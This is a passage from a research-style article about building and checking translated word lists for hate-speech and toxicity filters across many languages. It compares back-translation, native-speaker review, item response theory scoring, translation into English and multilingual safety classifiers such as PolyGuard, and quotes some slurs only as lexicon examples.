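All these classifiers date from 2021 or earlier, and larger language models now transfer much better between some languages. In *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), Bokaei, Magdy and Webber trained a separate copy of Meta's Llama 3 8B on hate speech in each of 14 languages and tested every copy on all 14. The model trained on Urdu scored 85 out of 100 on Hindi, the same as the one trained on Hindi. At the other extreme, the model trained on Chinese scored 38 on Arabic.

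Models generally transferred better between related languages. Across the 182 pairs of different languages, the rank correlation between linguistic similarity and score was 0.46, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. There were many exceptions, such as the model trained on Indonesian, which scored 79 on Persian, an unrelated language. Training on a group of languages that transferred well to each other never lowered a score and raised some by up to 6 points, while training on all 14 languages at once lowered the Persian and Malay scores by 16 points each.

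The HurtLex experiments cover only English, Spanish, Italian and German, so they can't show whether a list also helps more between related languages. The largest gain in the misogyny tests came between Spanish and Italian, but the capsule network gained almost nothing from its lexicons on the same pair.

Bokaei and colleagues also read examples to see which kinds of hate a model trained on one language could recognise in another. Models often recognised openly hateful posts with slurs or death wishes, even between distant languages. A model trained on Persian recognised a French post telling a "filthy race" to die. A model trained on Spanish caught crude insults against feminists in Chinese but missed a remark that blamed women for the ruin of a Tang dynasty emperor. The researchers chose these examples by hand and did not count how often models recognised each kind of hate.

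If the pattern holds, a translated list has less to add. Lists are best at catching open hate with familiar slurs, and newer models now recognise much of it without one. A list also helps little with the remark about the emperor, which contains no slur. A list could still contribute rare or local slurs that a model has seldom seen, but one translated from English is likely to lack the local ones.

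The rewriting experiments by El Attar and colleagues suggest the same thing, since only the older of their two models removed more toxicity when given the listed words. Bokaei and colleagues did not test a lexicon, so their results don't show whether HurtLex would still improve a model like Llama 3.

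## What can correct or replace a translated list?

People can correct most of the errors in a translated list, but each correction method catches only some of them. Even a fully corrected list would miss abusive text that contains no toxic words, so developers also look for ways to detect abuse without a list.

### Translating definitions

With a definition, a translator knows which sense of a word to translate. Meta's notes served this purpose for Toxicity-200. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*, go further and translate mainly the definitions. They studied the Grievance Dictionary, an English word list used to score texts for 22 warning signs of violence, such as desperation and threats. Native speakers translated the definitions of these signs into Dutch, German, Italian and French, and a model or a person then judges each sentence against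 them. A mistranslated word can't spoil this method, but judging sentences is slower than exact matching.

A developer who translates with a language model can put such guidance in the request. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a safety classifier for 46 languages, whose developers gave the translating model notes on each language's script, formality and loanwords. The notes for Hindi require Devanagari rather than Latin letters. This makes the Hindi tidier, but many people type Hindi in Latin letters, so the same instruction would leave out spellings that a word list needs.

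Writing a definition for each entry takes time. Definitions also can't prevent false alarms from correct translations like *zorra*, which means both "vixen" and "slut".

### Back-translation

In back-translation, software translates the new entry back into the original language, and the developer compares the result with the original. This is cheap and doesn't require anyone who speaks the other language. Korre, Muti and Barrón-Cedeño (2024), in *The Challenges of Creating a Parallel Multilingual Hate Speech Corpus*, tried it by translating 1,000 hateful English tweets into Greek and Italian and then back into English. They compared each tweet with its back-translation using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1. The average score was 0.96 for both languages.

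The high scores hid some serious errors. The table gives three Italian examples, with the score for the whole tweet.

| English | Italian translation | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "looking shit" (ugly) | *cercando merda*, "searching for shit" | Wrong sense | 0.97 |
| "beaners" (slur for Mexicans) | "beaners" | Untranslated | 0.96 |
| A slur for East Asians | *muso giallo*, roughly "yellow face" | Good | 0.92 |

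The good translation has the lowest score. *Cercando* passed because it correctly translates another sense of "looking", so it translates back to "looking". An untranslated word passes even more easily because it is still the original word. Back-translation would probably have missed many of the English words that Wiegand and Ruppenhofer found in their German list for this reason.

Back-translation can also hide a change in how toxic a text is. Korre and colleagues scored the texts with a separate toxicity classifier for each language. The average score fell from 0.54 for the English tweets to 0.37 for the Italian translations, then rose to 0.67 for the back-translations. Someone who compared only the two English versions would not have noticed any softening. The size of the drop is uncertain because different classifiers may use the scale differently. A single multilingual classifier rated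 the Italian translations slightly more toxic than the originals.

A developer can still use back-translation to decide which entries a speaker should check first, but it is a poor basis for accepting an entry without review.

### Checking entries against real usage

If people have labelled some texts in the language, a developer can calculate the precision of each entry and delete the worst ones. Costa-jussà and colleagues did this for *MuTox* with Spanish as well as English recordings. Of the 187 Spanish entries that matched anything, 110 had a precision above 0.4. The worst included *tonto* ("silly") and *maldito* ("damned"), mild insults like the English entries that had low precision.

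This check works best for common words. Many slurs are rare, and if an entry matches only two texts, its precision could be 0%, 50% or 100% by chance. The check also can't reveal missing words if the developer looks only at flagged texts.

A test set can have the same flaw without anyone noticing. Tian and Rizoiu examined an existing set of 2,000 sentences in five languages, half of which had high scores on the Grievance Dictionary. The other 1,000 were labelled "random", but 985 of them scored exactly zero and the rest scored close to zero, so someone had evidently selected them for their low scores. Annotators had nevertheless found at least one warning sign in 228 of them.

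That number probably overstates what the dictionary misses, because the annotators saw each sentence without the rest of the post and could mark slight or ambiguous signs. They rated only 27 of the sentences "moderate" or higher. For their own test, Tian and Rizoiu drew 1,500 sentences at random before running the dictionary, and 12.9% contained a warning sign. They also drew a sample of sentences with high dictionary scores, which shows how often matches are wrong, and a sample with low scores, which shows what the list misses. Only the random sample shows how common warning signs are overall.

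### Review by native speakers

Native speakers can find all the kinds of error described so far, as they did in the Greek and Bulgarian cleaning projects, but a thorough review takes a lot of work. To revise the Italian HurtLex, six trainees supervised by researchers removed 2,140 terms and added 3,419 new ones from websites, existing lists and online comments.

The removed terms included ordinary words like *adolescente* ("teenager"), English words like "wuss", and the scientific name of the chicken. These errors are surprising because HurtLex began as an Italian list. Its makers most likely also retrieved Italian words from BabelNet, which would explain the foreign and scientific names. The Italian version is therefore less reliable than its origin suggests, and poor results with it don't prove that an accurate list would be useless.

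The reviewers also added the plural, masculine and feminine forms of nouns and adjectives, and the verb forms that people use most often in insults. The revised list has 7,920 words, including 7,024 nouns and adjectives that come from 2,639 base forms.

Developers can reduce the work by reviewing a sample, as *Explain the Flag* did for English and French. Its two legal experts were satisfied with more than 90% of the sampled entries. If the rest are similar, a few hundred of the 3,904 English entries may still need correction, though most of the faults in the sample were minor.

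### Context labels and offensiveness scores

A context label lets the filter treat an ambiguous entry differently without removing it from the list. *Identifying Offensive Expressions of Opinion in Context* reports that the annotators who labelled MOL, the Portuguese lexicon, agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.73. *Contextual-Lexicon Approach for Abusive Language Detection* says the lexicon also includes clues to implicit insults, such as *voltar para a jaula* ("go back to the cage"), which implies that someone is a thief.

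A filter could flag an unambiguous insult at once, but flag an ambiguous word only when a classifier also flags the text or another listed word is nearby, because a word's label doesn't show which meaning the writer intended.

Offensiveness scores allow filters to use different cutoffs. On a scale of 1 to 5, a children's game might block every word above 2, while a news site might block only those above 4. For a revision of the Italian HurtLex, 81 people rated 1,238 nouns and adjectives from 1 to 5, or 0 if a word was not offensive. The researchers then dropped 66 words that at least a quarter of the raters had marked 0.

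#### How item response theory turns ratings into a score

People use rating scales differently. One person gives a 5 to any swearword, while another reserves it for the worst slurs, so a simple average would partly reflect who rated each word. The researchers used item response theory, a statistical method developed for exams, to separate a word's offensiveness from its raters' habits.

In an exam, the method estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Here, words take the place of students and raters take the place of questions. The model assumes that rater *j* has a private impression of word *i*:

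impression = λⱼ × θᵢ + random variation

θᵢ is the offensiveness of the word, which is the same for every rater. λⱼ measures how closely the rater's impressions follow it, so a rater who scores words almost at random has a λ near zero and little influence on the result. Each rater also has four thresholds, γ, which divide impressions into the five ratings. The probability that the rater chooses rating *c* is:

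P(rating = c) = Φ(γⱼ,c − λⱼθᵢ) − Φ(γⱼ,c₋₁ − λⱼθᵢ)

Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. The lowest rating has no lower threshold and the highest has no upper one.

Suppose a word has an offensiveness of 1, and two raters both have a λ of 1 but different thresholds:

| | Thresholds | Most likely rating | Probability of that rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 4 | 38% |
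| Bruno | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 3 | 38% |

Anna and Bruno find the word equally offensive, but a word has to seem more offensive to Bruno than to Anna before he rates it highly. The computer uses only the ratings to find the combination of word scores, λs and thresholds that best explains them all. Bruno's other ratings show that his 3 means about the same as Anna's 4.

The raters judged the words in two lists, two weeks apart. The researchers excluded 20 people whose λ or average threshold had changed noticeably between the lists, which left 61. They then rescaled the word scores to a range of 1 to 5. Sexist slurs were prominent among the highest-scoring words.

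Most of the 7,920 words have no ratings of their own. Synonyms and words with the same root share a score, although synonyms can differ greatly in force. Unrated verbs and interjections received fixed scores of 5 and 6.

When the researchers added the scored list to an Italian version of BERT, its accuracy at detecting hate speech rose on all three collections of comments. But on comments about the Italian president, the classifier missed more hate speech and its F1 score fell. The researchers compared it only with BERT without the list, so the gains may come from the better choice of words rather than from the scores.

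### Checking one entry from start to finish

The following example takes the English entry "prick" through all these checks for a Spanish list. The counts and scores are invented.

1. **Definition.** Without a definition, software might return *pinchazo*, the prick of a needle. The developer adds the note "vulgar insult for an unpleasant man", and a translator suggests *gilipollas* and *capullo*.
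2. **Back-translation.** *Pinchazo* comes back as "prick" and seems correct. *Capullo* comes back as "cocoon" and seems wrong, although it is a good translation for Spain. The developer therefore keeps all three for the next check.
3. **Real usage.** A Spanish speaker reads 50 random posts containing each word. *Gilipollas* is an insult in 45 of them and *capullo* in 20. All 50 posts with *pinchazo* are about injections, flat tyres or tapped phones, so the developer deletes it.
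4. **Native-speaker review.** A second speaker adds the plural *capullos* and notes that *gilipollas* doesn't change in the plural. The speaker also notes that both insults belong mainly to Spain, so a list for Mexico needs other words.
5. **Context label.** *Capullo* is marked as context-dependent, and *gilipollas* as offensive in any context. The five harmless posts were from friends teasing each other, which the label can't prevent.
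6. **Score.** Raters' judgements produce a score of 3.6 for *gilipollas* and 2.9 for *capullo*.

The filter now flags *gilipollas* directly and sends posts with *capullo* to a classifier. Finally, a speaker reads a random sample of posts the filter did not flag and adds any missing insults to the list.

Reading 50 posts for each of the 143 entries in the median Toxicity-200 list would mean reading 7,150 posts, which would take about 20 hours at ten seconds per post. Doing this for 200 languages would take roughly 4,000 hours, and the smaller languages may not have 50 posts for each entry.

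### Translating the text instead of the list

Instead of using a list, one can translate each post into English and run an English toxicity classifier on the result. The software then translates whole sentences, which give it context that a list entry lacks. Bell and colleagues tested this in 17 languages and measured results by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

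In 13 of 16 languages (81.3%), the best combination of translation system and English classifier outperformed the best available classifier that read the original text but had been trained on a different kind of data. The table shows some of the results.

| Language | Classifier on the original text | Translation into English |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.82 |
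| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Hebrew | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Translation scored lower than the other method in Arabic and Hindi and tied with it in Hebrew. It scored higher in 13 languages, but in four of them (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) both methods scored below 0.5, so neither was usable. That leaves nine languages in which translation beat both the other method and guessing. The data for those four languages and Hindi all come from one dataset, so a problem with its labels may partly explain these results.

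The comparison is also slightly biased towards translation, because the researchers could choose the best of many combinations after seeing the results. When they used the same classifier for both methods, translation still performed better in 12 languages.

Seven languages had a classifier trained on the same kind of data as the test, and these classifiers were harder to beat. Translation scored higher in Amharic, German and Turkish, lower in Spanish (0.91 against 0.92) and Russian (0.90 against 0.97), and the same after rounding in French and Italian.

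Translating posts helped more in languages with more online text and better translation systems, so it offers least to the languages that most need an alternative to lists. It also takes more computation, because it has to translate every post, while a developer translates a list only once. Translation can still hide an insult, for example by turning "hoe" into the garden tool.

### Multilingual classifiers

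A multilingual classifier can check a text without translation. In the *MuTox* study, Costa-jussà and colleagues compared one with the Toxicity-200 lists on the same machine transcripts of speech. They set the classifier's precision to match the list's, or to 0.3 where the list's was lower, and then compared recall.

| Language | List: precision | List: recall | Classifier: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
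| English | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Polish | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Finnish | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Mandarin | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Urdu | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Average of 30 languages | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

The Polish list found more of the toxic recordings than the classifier did, but 88% of the recordings it flagged were harmless. The list's measured recall is probably too high in most of the languages, because the researchers used list matches to choose some of the recordings, which made toxic speech containing a listed word more likely to be in the test.

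The classifier needed little training data in each language. Trained only on English and Spanish, it had an average AUC of 0.78 on the transcripts in the other languages, compared with 0.80 when trained on all 30. *Omnilingual MT* reports that the classifier's successor, OmniTOX, reached 0.82 when trained only on English and Spanish.

#### PolyGuard and translated training data

Newer safety classifiers check chatbot conversations for many kinds of harm, including hate speech, but translation errors can reach them through their training data. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained models for 17 languages on 1.91 million examples. Software had translated 1.47 million of these from English, and the rest came from real conversations. One of the two translation systems was a version of NLLB, the model family that turned "gangly" into a Catalan insult. *PL-Guard* (2025), a study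 of safety classifiers for Polish, also points out this heavy reliance on machine translation.

Human raters gave a sample of the translations an average score of 81 out of 100. Their majority judgement of whether a text was harmful was nearly always the same for the English text and its translation. However, the sample had only 50 items per language, and individual raters often disagreed.

PolyGuard's best model had an F1 score of 87 on the project's own test, which is also translated from English, compared with 68 for Meta's Llama Guard 3. The PolyGuard model scored 83 on the non-English part of RTP-LX, where the Toxicity-200 lists flagged 24.3% of the toxic prompts. Even with no false alarms, a filter with that recall would have an F1 score of only 39. The two studies may have prepared the data differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

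Kumar and colleagues also trained versions on only one kind of data. The table gives the results for the model based on Ministral, a small language model.

| Training data | F1 on PolyGuard's translated test | Recall on outside collections of harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 84 | 77 |
| Real conversations only | 63 | 86 |
| Both | 83 | 77 |

Training on translations helped most with a translated test. Training on real conversations gave better results on the outside collections, even though there were less than a third as many conversations as translations. The last column doesn't count false alarms, so the model trained on conversations may simply flag more text. Removing poor translations from the training data had no consistent effect.

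Naively translated training data worsened the classifier in LionGuard 2, the Singapore system, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field.

If the training data and the test both come from English, neither is likely to contain local insults like *behenchod*, and a high score won't show that they are missing. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 27 safety benchmarks and found that only 7 focus on languages with few resources. They also criticise average scores, which can hide poor results in individual languages.

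### Combining a list with a language model

A list can also supply a language model with words it may not know, and the model can decide what they mean in context. *Explain the Flag* describes a system that does this with its Wiktionary lists for English, French and Greek. It checks a text in two ways:

- **With the list.** The software reduces words to their dictionary forms and looks for listed terms. It then gives the language model the text and a description of all the term's meanings, and the model decides whether the writer used the offensive one. For example, the Greek *aderfí* can mean "sister", "nun" or an insult for a gay man.
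- **Without the list.** The model judges whether the text attacks people because of their identity, whatever words it contains.

The system flags the text if either check finds hate speech, and writes an explanation for the user. The researchers tested it on 1,600 tweets, each labelled by three annotators. The table gives F1 scores for the two checks separately and together.

| Language and model | With the list | Without the list | Both |
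|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| French, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Greek, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| English, small Llama model | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| French, small Llama model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Greek, small Llama model | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The list check alone found only 29–36% of the hateful tweets, but 81–100% of what it flagged was hateful. That precision is much higher than plain lists usually achieve, though high precision is easier to reach when about half of the tweets are hateful, as they were here. The study reports no plain-matching result for the same tweets, so we can't tell how much the descriptions helped.

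Adding the list raised the score in five of the six cases, with the largest gain for the small model in French. Claude Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025, and newer models may gain less because they recognize more slurs. The researchers argue that averages understate a list's value because it mainly helps catch rare or new terms, which seldom appear in test data. This is plausible for local slurs, but they did not test it separately.

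### The case for keeping lists

Lists are still fast and transparent, and a moderator can add a new slur the day it appears. Many small languages still have no tested classifier. Developers still use lists. For example, *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes a system for rewriting toxic sentences that relies on TextDetox's lists for 15 languages, even though the Hindi list has only 133 entries.

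The main objection is that a bad list can give false assurance. In the *MuTox* test, 278 of the 1,486 Urdu recordings were toxic, and the Urdu list caught at most one of them. A developer who had only the list would have concluded that the recordings contained almost no toxic speech. The classifier caught 92% of the toxic recordings from the same transcripts, so the transcripts contained signs of toxicity. The list may have failed because its spellings or script differed from those in the transcripts, but the developer would have had no warning of this mismatch.

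Tian and Rizoiu accept that word lists are useful for finding and measuring texts, but argue that nobody should validate a list only on texts it selected. Even without a classifier, a developer can test a list by having a speaker read random texts that it did not flag. If the speaker reads 300 and finds nothing toxic, the true share of toxic texts among the unflagged ones is probably below 1%, at the 95% confidence level. If the speaker finds 30, the list misses many toxic texts, and those 30 are a good place to look for the missing words.
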